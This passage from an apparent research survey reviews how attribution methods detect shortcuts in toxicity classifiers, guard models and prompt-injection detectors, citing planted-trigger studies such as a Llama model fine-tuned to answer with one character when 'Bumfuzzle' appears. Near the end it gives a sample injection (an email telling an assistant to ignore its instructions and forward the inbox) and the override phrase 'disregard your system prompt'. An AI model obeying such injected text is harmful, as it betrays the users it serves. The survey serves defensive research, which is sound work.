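| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |

| Method on the LSTM | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 0.37 (2) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
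| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.59 (6) | 0.48 (31) | 0.60 (21) |
| Gradient×input | 1.00 (1) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.71 (29) | 0.78 (20) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| Random scores | 0.03 (27) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |

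Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did best overall on the LSTM but was among the worst methods on BERT, where it ranked the single planted token first in only 41% of comments. The plain gradient found nearly every planted token on BERT, and it did almost as well on film reviews, where its lowest precision was 0.87.

LIME with 3,000 copies always ranked BERT's single planted token first, but it did worse when the shortcut involved two tokens. For the token in context, its precision was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77, which means that it usually found one of the two tokens and ranked the other far lower. Increasing Integrated Gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps on BERT raised its precision on the toxicity data by at most 0.02. These figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

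### Why the gradient's length worked on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. That could explain why the plain gradient did better on BERT, but not why other scores computed from the same gradients did so badly there.

The methods differ in how they turn a vector into one number. Suppose a token's gradient is (3, −4) and its embedding is (4, 3). The gradient's length is 5, the average of its entries is −0.5, and gradient×input is 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. The model is very sensitive to this token, but not to shrinking its embedding towards zero.

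BERT's design makes this kind of cancellation systematic. BERT adds each token's word embedding to vectors for its position and text segment. Before the first layer, it subtracts the mean of the resulting numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every number in a token's word embedding therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the entries of each token's gradient must average to zero, apart from rounding errors. These errors are probably largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary. A planted token would then rank at the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise, which roughly matches the second row of the BERT table.

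Multiplying all the numbers by a constant has no effect either. If gradient×input uses the summed embeddings, its scores are therefore close to zero for every word, and the ranking depends on tiny residues. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline only scales the embeddings up, so the output stays the same along almost the whole path and integrating adds nothing. This would explain why the two methods had identical precision on BERT in all nine combinations, and why more steps didn't help. Bastings and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and whether it holds depends on where their software read the embeddings.

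The BERT results, both the success and the failures, may not carry over to guard models. Llama-type models normalise the input to each layer but also carry the original embedding forward through skip connections, so the cancellation isn't exact. The mask baseline, which helped on BERT, isn't available for most of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses it, but on a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position.

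### Choosing a method in advance

A method's reputation or mathematical guarantees are poor reasons to choose it. Integrated Gradients satisfies more axioms than the plain gradient, yet it would have missed most of the planted tokens in BERT. An auditor looking for suspicious words can use the gradient's length, which some researchers reject because it has no sign. Adding a suspicious word to other texts will show which way it pushes the verdict.

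Researchers often use an attribution method without first testing it on a planted shortcut. *DBR* (2025), which presents a way of training language models to rely less on shortcuts, treats the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores as the shortcuts. It explains the probability, which did worse with a mask baseline in all three BERT toxicity tests. It also scores each word by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum, a version that Bastings and colleagues didn't test. That version might work well, and checking it with a planted token would take little effort.

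An auditor could fine-tune a copy of a guard model on prompts with planted tokens, see which attribution method finds them, and use that method on the original model. The copy needs both a single-token shortcut and one that involves several words, because LIME performed so differently on the two. This assumes that a method that finds planted tokens will also find the original model's own shortcuts.

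### Planted cues in newer language models

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Llama 3.2 1B is a small chat model that writes text from left to right, as most guard models do. A mildly trained version kept its general abilities, but an aggressively trained one's accuracy on school maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%. The table shows how much of the attribution fell on the planted word; higher scores are better.

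| Method | Mild training | Aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one token at a time with a blank | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Integrated Gradients came last on both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the unnatural inputs along its path may be the cause. They didn't test the plain gradient, which came first on BERT, so we don't know whether it would also have come first here. The scores for the mild version are hard to interpret. Replacing tokens one at a time directly measures what happens when the planted word disappears, yet even that method scored only 0.078, perhaps partly because of how the scores were calculated.

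"Bumfuzzle" is an easy cue to recognise. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic one, the names of actors in film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews, in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the planted names occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name in positive reviews with the name planted in negative ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When they occurred in 1%, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the text. Even when the names occurred in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, they lowered accuracy by 4 points.

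Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the bad actor's name from random names in the same reviews. LIME and their own method both did this better than Integrated Gradients at every frequency they tried. Their method finds the attention heads that push the model towards one label and traces what those heads read from each word. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so it had an advantage in the test. They also warn that the method could highlight a full stop if the model collects information from the whole sentence there.

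None of these newer models was used to detect harmful text, but both studies are still a reason not to make Integrated Gradients the default for guard models.

### Cues the investigator doesn't know about

In all these tests, the researchers knew which word to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They used only images: hand X-rays that a model uses to estimate a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs.

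They planted three signals, each tied to a single label. A hospital tag and a pattern of stripes were easy to see, but a slight blur in the background was not. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they ran an insertion test, adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the label tied to that signal. They classed a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

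They compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomization tests. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table, SmoothGrad averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image, and all the images are hand X-rays that contain the signal.

| Similarity between the heatmap and the signal's location | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
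|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, model relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, model ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, model relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for models that ignored it (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71). The tag's sharp edges may explain this, and rare words could have the same effect in text. An auditor who finds a suspicious word in a heatmap therefore still needs an insertion test.

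In the paper's table, the heatmaps barely revealed the blur. But the appendix gives much higher numbers, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so this result is uncertain.

An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps for a model that relied on it and a normal model had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning. By their own rule of thumb, three of the four methods produced quite different maps for the two models, but an investigator usually has only one model and so can't compare them. A heatmap also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Likewise, if a guard model treats prompts with a certain opening phrase as harmless, heatmaps of prompts without that phrase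 can't highlight it.

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, most of them with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for models that did rely on a planted signal:

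| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people a little more sceptical of the model, but the typical participant remained undecided, even after a warning. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores from TCAV tended to reject the model. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so someone has to think of the tag first.

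### From planted tokens to tone, dialect and format

Attribution has done somewhat better at finding unknown cues in text, at least when the cues are individual tokens. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained BERT to classify tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They combined Integrated Gradients rankings across many misclassified tweets and ignored the words in a hate-speech dictionary. The top remaining tokens, none of which had been planted, were ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". Masking one of these changed the prediction in 7% to 14% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token, which confirmed that the classifier relied on them.

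Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in a film review classifier. The students identified 31.6% of them with Integrated Gradients and 47.0% with a method that highlights words in influential training examples. They knew they were looking for specific words and could test their own sentences on the model, so an auditor without that help may identify fewer.

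Planted tokens closely resemble some natural cues. A toxicity filter that reacts to the name of an ethnic group has something close to a single-token shortcut. Numerical ratings in film reviews are a natural shortcut with several tokens. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring words in 78% of reviews that contained a rating with Integrated Gradients, and in 64% with plain gradients. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the classifier's predictions, while reversing it, for example from 1 to 9, changed 34%. A removal test alone would therefore have made the rating look much less important than it was.

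But #0 and #1 are easier to find than most natural cues. They have no other meaning, they predict the label perfectly and they override everything else in the text. A swear word in a toxic comment overlaps with the actual harm, so it's unclear how much of the score it should get. Natural cues are also less reliable, although the experiment with actors' names shows that a classifier may pick up rare and imperfect ones.

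Tone and dialect differ more fundamentally because they are spread across many words. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. The real ones all came from one news agency, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the agency's house style. Verma trained a linear model on word frequencies, removed the words with the largest weights and trained it again. Removing the top 100 words lowered the F1 score from 0.981 to 0.960, and removing the top 1,000 lowered it only to 0.926. The words with the largest weights included "said" and weekday names for real news, and "video" and "featured" for fake news.

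A heatmap of this linear model would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't make the house style obvious because it would faintly tint hundreds of ordinary words. Precision can't measure success here either, since there is no short list of correct tokens. The same problem would arise with a toxicity filter that has learned to treat a dialect as a sign of toxicity.

Format cues can be even harder to identify from attributions, because they may not consist of words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients clearly highlighted a planted word, but when the cue was the length of the text, the high scores were spread over the words around the length limit. A reader of that heatmap would look for the cue in the meaning of those words.

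Researchers could plant such cues, for example by rewriting some of a guard model's training prompts in very formal English, labeling them all harmless and confirming that the model has learned to associate formality with harmlessness. They would then show people the heatmaps and ask what the model relies on, rather than counting top-ranked tokens. To measure the reliance itself, they would rewrite harmful prompts in the same formal style and count how many the model no longer flags.

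## Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers can learn to rely on identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a group of people, without anyone planting them as cues. An early filter from Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

### How group names became signs of abuse

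Jigsaw had trained the filter, a convolutional neural network, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was about

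0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other terms. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
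| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |

Most training examples containing the word "gay" were toxic, so a model that predicted "toxic" from that word alone would usually be right. The data had too few harmless examples for the model to learn that the word itself is harmless.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", and filled them with 51 identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so differences in error rates between terms had to come from the terms themselves. They summarised these differences by adding up, over all terms t,

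|FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the overall false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the filter flags, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences with term t.

They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they chose passages of the lengths at which harmless examples were missing. Retraining on the larger dataset lowered the sum by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%. The filter could still tell ordinary toxic comments from harmless ones almost as well as before.

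All this evidence comes from changing inputs and training data, not from heatmaps. But the test covers only terms that someone thought to list.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

Attributions can also help correct a classifier once the suspect words are known. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, fine-tuned BERT to detect hate speech on Gab, a social network where it is common. They took 25 group terms from the highest-weighted words of a linear classifier trained on the same posts, then checked how BERT treated them.

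The attribution method Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) masks a word and measures how far the model's score for "hate" falls relative to "non-hate". It repeats this with different neighbouring words, generated by a language model, and averages the results. A high score therefore means the word pushes the model towards "hate" in many contexts. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 highest-scoring words.

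Kennedy and colleagues then retrained BERT with a penalty on these scores:

loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the group terms in a post, φ(w) is the SOC score of term w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a simpler version that masks the word without rewriting its neighbours, and a baseline that deletes the 25 terms from every text.

They counted false positives by running the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the terms, assuming that none of the articles was hate speech. *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021) repeated most of the experiment.

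| Training on Gab posts | F1 on Gab, original | News articles flagged, original | F1 on Gab, repeated | News articles flagged, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Group terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| Simple masking penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 56.5 | 9.8% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | not reported | not reported |

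In the original experiment, the strong SOC penalty cut false positives by more than half and hardly changed F1. The share of hateful Gab posts the classifier caught rose from 66.8% to 69.4%, so the drop in false positives wasn't just the result of flagging less across the board. Deleting the identity terms reduced false positives about as much but made the classifier miss more hate speech, some of which is recognisable only from the group it attacks.

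The false positive counts are based on the classifier's decisions on real articles, so they would hold even if the SOC scores were unfaithful. The penalty also targets how much the classifier's output changes when a word is removed. The gradients that ToxiTrace penalises are easier to reduce without changing the classifier's behaviour.

The size of the benefit is less certain. When Purohit and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a smaller gain from the weak SOC penalty on Gab than the original study had. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty lowered false positives from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study, but false positives rose from 8.1% to 9.1% in the repetition. Both changes are small compared with the variation between training runs.

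Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions can also identify individual biased predictions. They replaced the group term in a comment with another of the same kind, such as "Christian" for "Muslim", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They compared this change with the group term's attribution score, using 16 variants of attribution methods. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families.

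Masking and the gradient's length were among the best methods. Averaging the gradient's entries did much worse, as it had with planted tokens in BERT. On comments about race, Wang and colleagues split the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into two halves according to the gradient's length at the group term. Swapping the term changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 points in the other half. This is encouraging for guard models, which often have the same architecture.

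Part of that gap may reflect saturation, though, because when a model is very confident, its probability gradients are small and swapping any word barely changes its output. Comparing the group term with an ordinary word in the same comment would show how much of the result is specific to group terms.

Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched swapping identity terms in a few hundred validation comments, which also often takes fewer resources. Penalising attributions in training reduced several kinds of bias. After this training, attention weights were much worse at revealing biased verdicts, but masking and the gradient's length still worked. Before relying on a particular kind of explanation, an auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model against it.

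### Plausible highlights and biased classifiers

An attribution that highlights "Muslims" in a hateful post looks right, as does one that highlights "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions. But the classifier may be flagging every mention of Muslims, hateful or not.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to measure plausibility, faithfulness and bias on the same classifiers. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the group it targeted and, unless it was normal, highlighted the words that justified the label. Mathew and colleagues trained some classifiers on the labels alone and others with an extra objective that pushed attention weights towards the highlighted words.

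In the table, "harmless mentions" measures how well a classifier ranks toxic posts that don't mention a group above normal posts that do. Plausibility is the F1 score for agreement with the annotators' highlights. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the ERASER removal scores for the top five words. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Classifier and attribution | Accuracy | Harmless mentions | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
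|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.621 | 0.662 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Same, trained on highlights | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Same, trained on highlights | 0.698 | 0.745 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Same, trained on highlights | 0.698 | 0.745 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

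Training on annotators' highlights made the recurrent network's attention resemble those highlights much more closely, but the network handled harmless mentions of identity groups slightly worse. Mathew and colleagues overlook this exception when they say that the highlights reduced bias on every measure. BERT handled harmless mentions better after the same training, but its heatmaps agreed less with the annotators. In both cases, the plausibility of a model's explanations was a poor guide to its bias.

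Faithfulness depended on the attribution method as well as the classifier. The BERT model trained on highlights was the most accurate. It had the best comprehensiveness of any model when explained with LIME, but the worst sufficiency when explained with attention. Mathew and colleagues didn't test gradient methods.

Small differences are also less conclusive because some of the dataset's labels are questionable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a newer classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, which would especially distort the score for harmless mentions.

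In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared two attribution methods using heatmaps alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 news site comments and explained its verdicts with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They report that SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread its scores over many. They interpret the spread as sensitivity to context and attribute some false positives to single trigger words that SHAP highlighted.

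The heatmaps don't establish either interpretation. Scores may be spread out because the classifier uses context or because the method is noisy. Integrated Gradients missed most planted tokens in the similar BERT. The paper's word-by-word examples also use different comments for each method. SHAP explains a correctly flagged comment and a false positive, while Integrated Gradients explains a correctly classified harmless comment, in which the highest-scoring words include "away", "war" and "to".

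Dhara and Sheth chose to study individual cases rather than run removal or insertion tests. Their classifier made only 118 false positives on 4,000 test comments, so they could easily have masked the suspected trigger word in each false positive and, as a control, masked random words instead.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Even a faithful score for a group name is ambiguous. It could mean that the classifier needs a target before it calls a post hate speech, which is correct, or that it flags any post with that name, which is the bias Dixon and colleagues found. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, separate the two possibilities by giving each word two scores:

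- **Necessity** is how often the verdict changes when the word is replaced.
- **Sufficiency** is how often the verdict stays the same when the word is kept and other words are replaced.

In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate surprises" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because "I work with women" isn't either. High sufficiency here means that the word alone is enough, unlike in ERASER's measure of the same name.

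The two scores also distinguish the toy filters that Integrated Gradients could not. When both cues are present, each cue is sufficient but not necessary in the filter that either cue can trigger, and necessary but not sufficient in the filter that requires both.

Balkır and colleagues use a language model to write the replacements, so that the texts have no missing words. They trained it only on harmless text. Otherwise it might write something hateful around "Muslims", the classifier would rightly flag the result, and the word would wrongly appear sufficient to trigger the flag.

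One of their BERT classifiers gave these results for "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims:

| Word | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| women | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| disgust, in the sentence about women | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| disgust, in the sentence about Muslims | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The classifier flagged the sentence about women only when it contained both the target and the insult. In the other sentence, "Muslims" was enough to trigger a flag, and replacing "disgust" rarely changed the classification.

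Balkır and colleagues checked whether sufficiency predicts false positives. They trained six BERT classifiers, using three datasets with either hate or abuse labels, and calculated average scores on hateful sentences from HateCheck, a public collection of short test sentences. They then ran the classifiers on 45 neutral or positive sentences about each group. These are the results for "Muslims":

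| Training data and label | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

SHAP gave almost the same score to the two classifiers trained on Founta and Davidson abuse labels, although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Sufficiency clearly separated them. LIME gave a score near zero to the classifier trained on Davidson hate labels, despite its 78% false positive rate. For "women", however, SHAP did as well as sufficiency. Both gave their three highest scores to the only three classifiers that flagged more than 2% of the harmless sentences.

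Low necessity predicted a different error, in which the classifier flags insults aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The classifier trained on Founta abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both group names and flagged 37% of these insults.

These attribution scores come from counting verdicts on rewritten texts, which an auditor can read to check whether the changes make sense. The method doesn't need gradients, so it also works on a guard model. It needs many rewritten texts, around 100 per word, so an auditor might test only the words with the largest gradients.

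### Identity terms in current moderation systems

Outsiders can usually only submit texts to commercial online moderation services and receive results, so they cannot use gradient methods. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five such services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They found that the services often relied on group names to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many replies that criticised hate speech and too many slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, but missed hate expressed indirectly.

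In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) examined five openly available systems, including current guard models, in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version to compare harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as criticism that quotes it, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. The table gives the errors for two of the languages.

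| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

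The systems were reliably worse than individual native speakers at separating the two kinds of sentence in 51 of 55 system-language combinations. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the outputs of all five systems depend largely on the form of a text.

The keyword list certainly relied on identity terms, because its matches are visible. Terms such as "gay" and "black" accounted for most of the hate it caught and also produced its false positives. The guard models' reliance on these terms is an inference from their errors. The harmless and hateful sentences differ in more than one word, so the results don't show which words led to the verdicts. The guard models were also built to judge requests to chatbots rather than online comments. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops moderation systems of the kind the paper favours.

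Flag rates on real text are even harder to interpret. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran guard models on sentences from the web. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 43.6% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences with Central American mentions, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a term from a blocklist of sexual terms, so the guard models may have reacted to those terms instead of the region. Replacing "Honduran" with "Norwegian" in the same sentences would show whether the region mattered.

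*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports a test of this kind on four general-purpose language models used as hate speech classifiers. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% against HateCheck's labels. Yet changing only the group name changed the classification in 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Every version of these templates was hateful, so a changed classification meant the model flagged an attack on one group but missed the same attack on another.

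## Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors and refusing models

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's inbox. Prompt-injection detectors screen text for such attacks before it reaches the model. Attacks often contain words like "ignore", so a detector can learn to treat those words as signs of an attack, much as toxicity filters learned to treat the names of groups as signs of toxicity. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term over-defense for cases where a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks.

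### What the attention map suggested and what the benchmark showed

Li and Liu illustrated the problem with an attention map of one sentence, in which a programmer asks whether it is fine to ignore a warning. ProtectAI v2, an openly available detector, wrongly flagged the sentence and put very high attention on "ignore". Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, spread its attention over the whole sentence and did not flag it. Both detectors are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT.

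The attention map suggests that "ignore" triggered the false alarm, but it can't confirm this. Attention weights don't directly measure influence on the output, and because "ignore" is the main verb, a detector that used the meaning of the whole sentence might also give it a high weight. Replacing "ignore" with "skip" and running the detector again would have tested the idea.

Instead, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain trigger words:

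1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and subtracted one rank from the other. A word that ranks 3,000th in harmless prompts and 100th in attacks scores 2,900.
2. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise filtered the highest-scoring words, which left 113 trigger words.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and human reviewers then checked that none of them contained an attack.

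The words in NotInject were chosen without using attention, so the dataset tests the general idea of trigger words, not the attention map. The table shows how often four detectors flagged NotInject prompts, other harmless prompts and real attacks.

| Detector | NotInject, 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 14% | 49% |
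| Meta's PromptGuard | 97% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 9% | 11% | 19% | 14% | 77% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly everything, including most harmless prompts from other sources, so we can learn little about trigger words from its results. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject but missed most attacks.

ProtectAI v2 provides the best evidence for a shortcut, but NotInject shows only that it often flags harmless prompts containing trigger words, not that the words are the reason. It flagged NotInject prompts much more often than other harmless prompts, of which it flagged 14% on average. That average combines two sets, with rates of 3% and 25%, and the 25% is about the same as its rate on NotInject prompts with one trigger word. NotInject prompts with more trigger words also cover different topics. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the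 113 prompts with one trigger word to 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

### Finding trigger words by brute force

Li and Liu found the trigger words of an early version of InjecGuard without any attribution method. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. This is an insertion test that starts from an empty text. A single token can't be an attack, so every flag is an error. But the test can't find multi-word cues, and a single token is an unfamiliar input for a detector trained on whole prompts.

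GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the detector. The share of NotInject prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training prompts and NotInject from the same instructions, so InjecGuard may partly have learned to recognise their style.

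*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless questions to assistants for six subjects, such as travel and films. InjecGuard flagged about 1% of the questions about Python code but at least 98% in each of the other five subjects, where it also missed at least 98% of the attacks. InjecGuard may have failed to generalise, but almost every verdict in those five subjects would also be wrong if the evaluation had swapped the two labels, so the result is weak evidence about trigger words.

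*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides clearer evidence that such retraining doesn't carry over well to other prompts. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa detector with and without 419 extra harmless prompts containing security language. The extra prompts lowered its false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on harmless test prompts that Shire and Kim had written in a similar way. On harmless security-related prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. If the retraining had removed a general reliance on security words, both rates should have fallen substantially.

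### Reading the cues from a linear detector

Shire and Kim also trained a detector simple enough to read directly. It represents a prompt by TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the prompt but rare in other prompts. The log-odds of an attack are

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ weight(w) · TF-IDF(w)

where the sum covers single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each term in the sum is an exact attribution, because the model is linear. Security-related words had some of the largest weights, including "tool" (5.88), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "instructions" (4.53).

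The detector assigned a 0.717 probability of attack (log-odds of 0.93) to a harmless prompt asking why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase in a legal research tool. If "disregard" had a TF-IDF value of 0.18, it would contribute 5.18 × 0.18 = 0.93 to the log-odds, enough to account for the whole margin above the 0.5 probability threshold.

However, Shire and Kim's published list leaves out the words with the highest weights, such as "and", "the" and "you", because they are generic. The detector uses those words too, perhaps because they reflect how the attacks in its training data were written. Leaving them out makes the explanation more plausible but less complete.

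Words that tell a model to override its instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections, and references to systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2%. Both cues therefore occur in real text, but these percentages include prompts that the detector did not flag. Removing the cues from the false positives and counting how many the detector no longer flags would show how much the cues matter.

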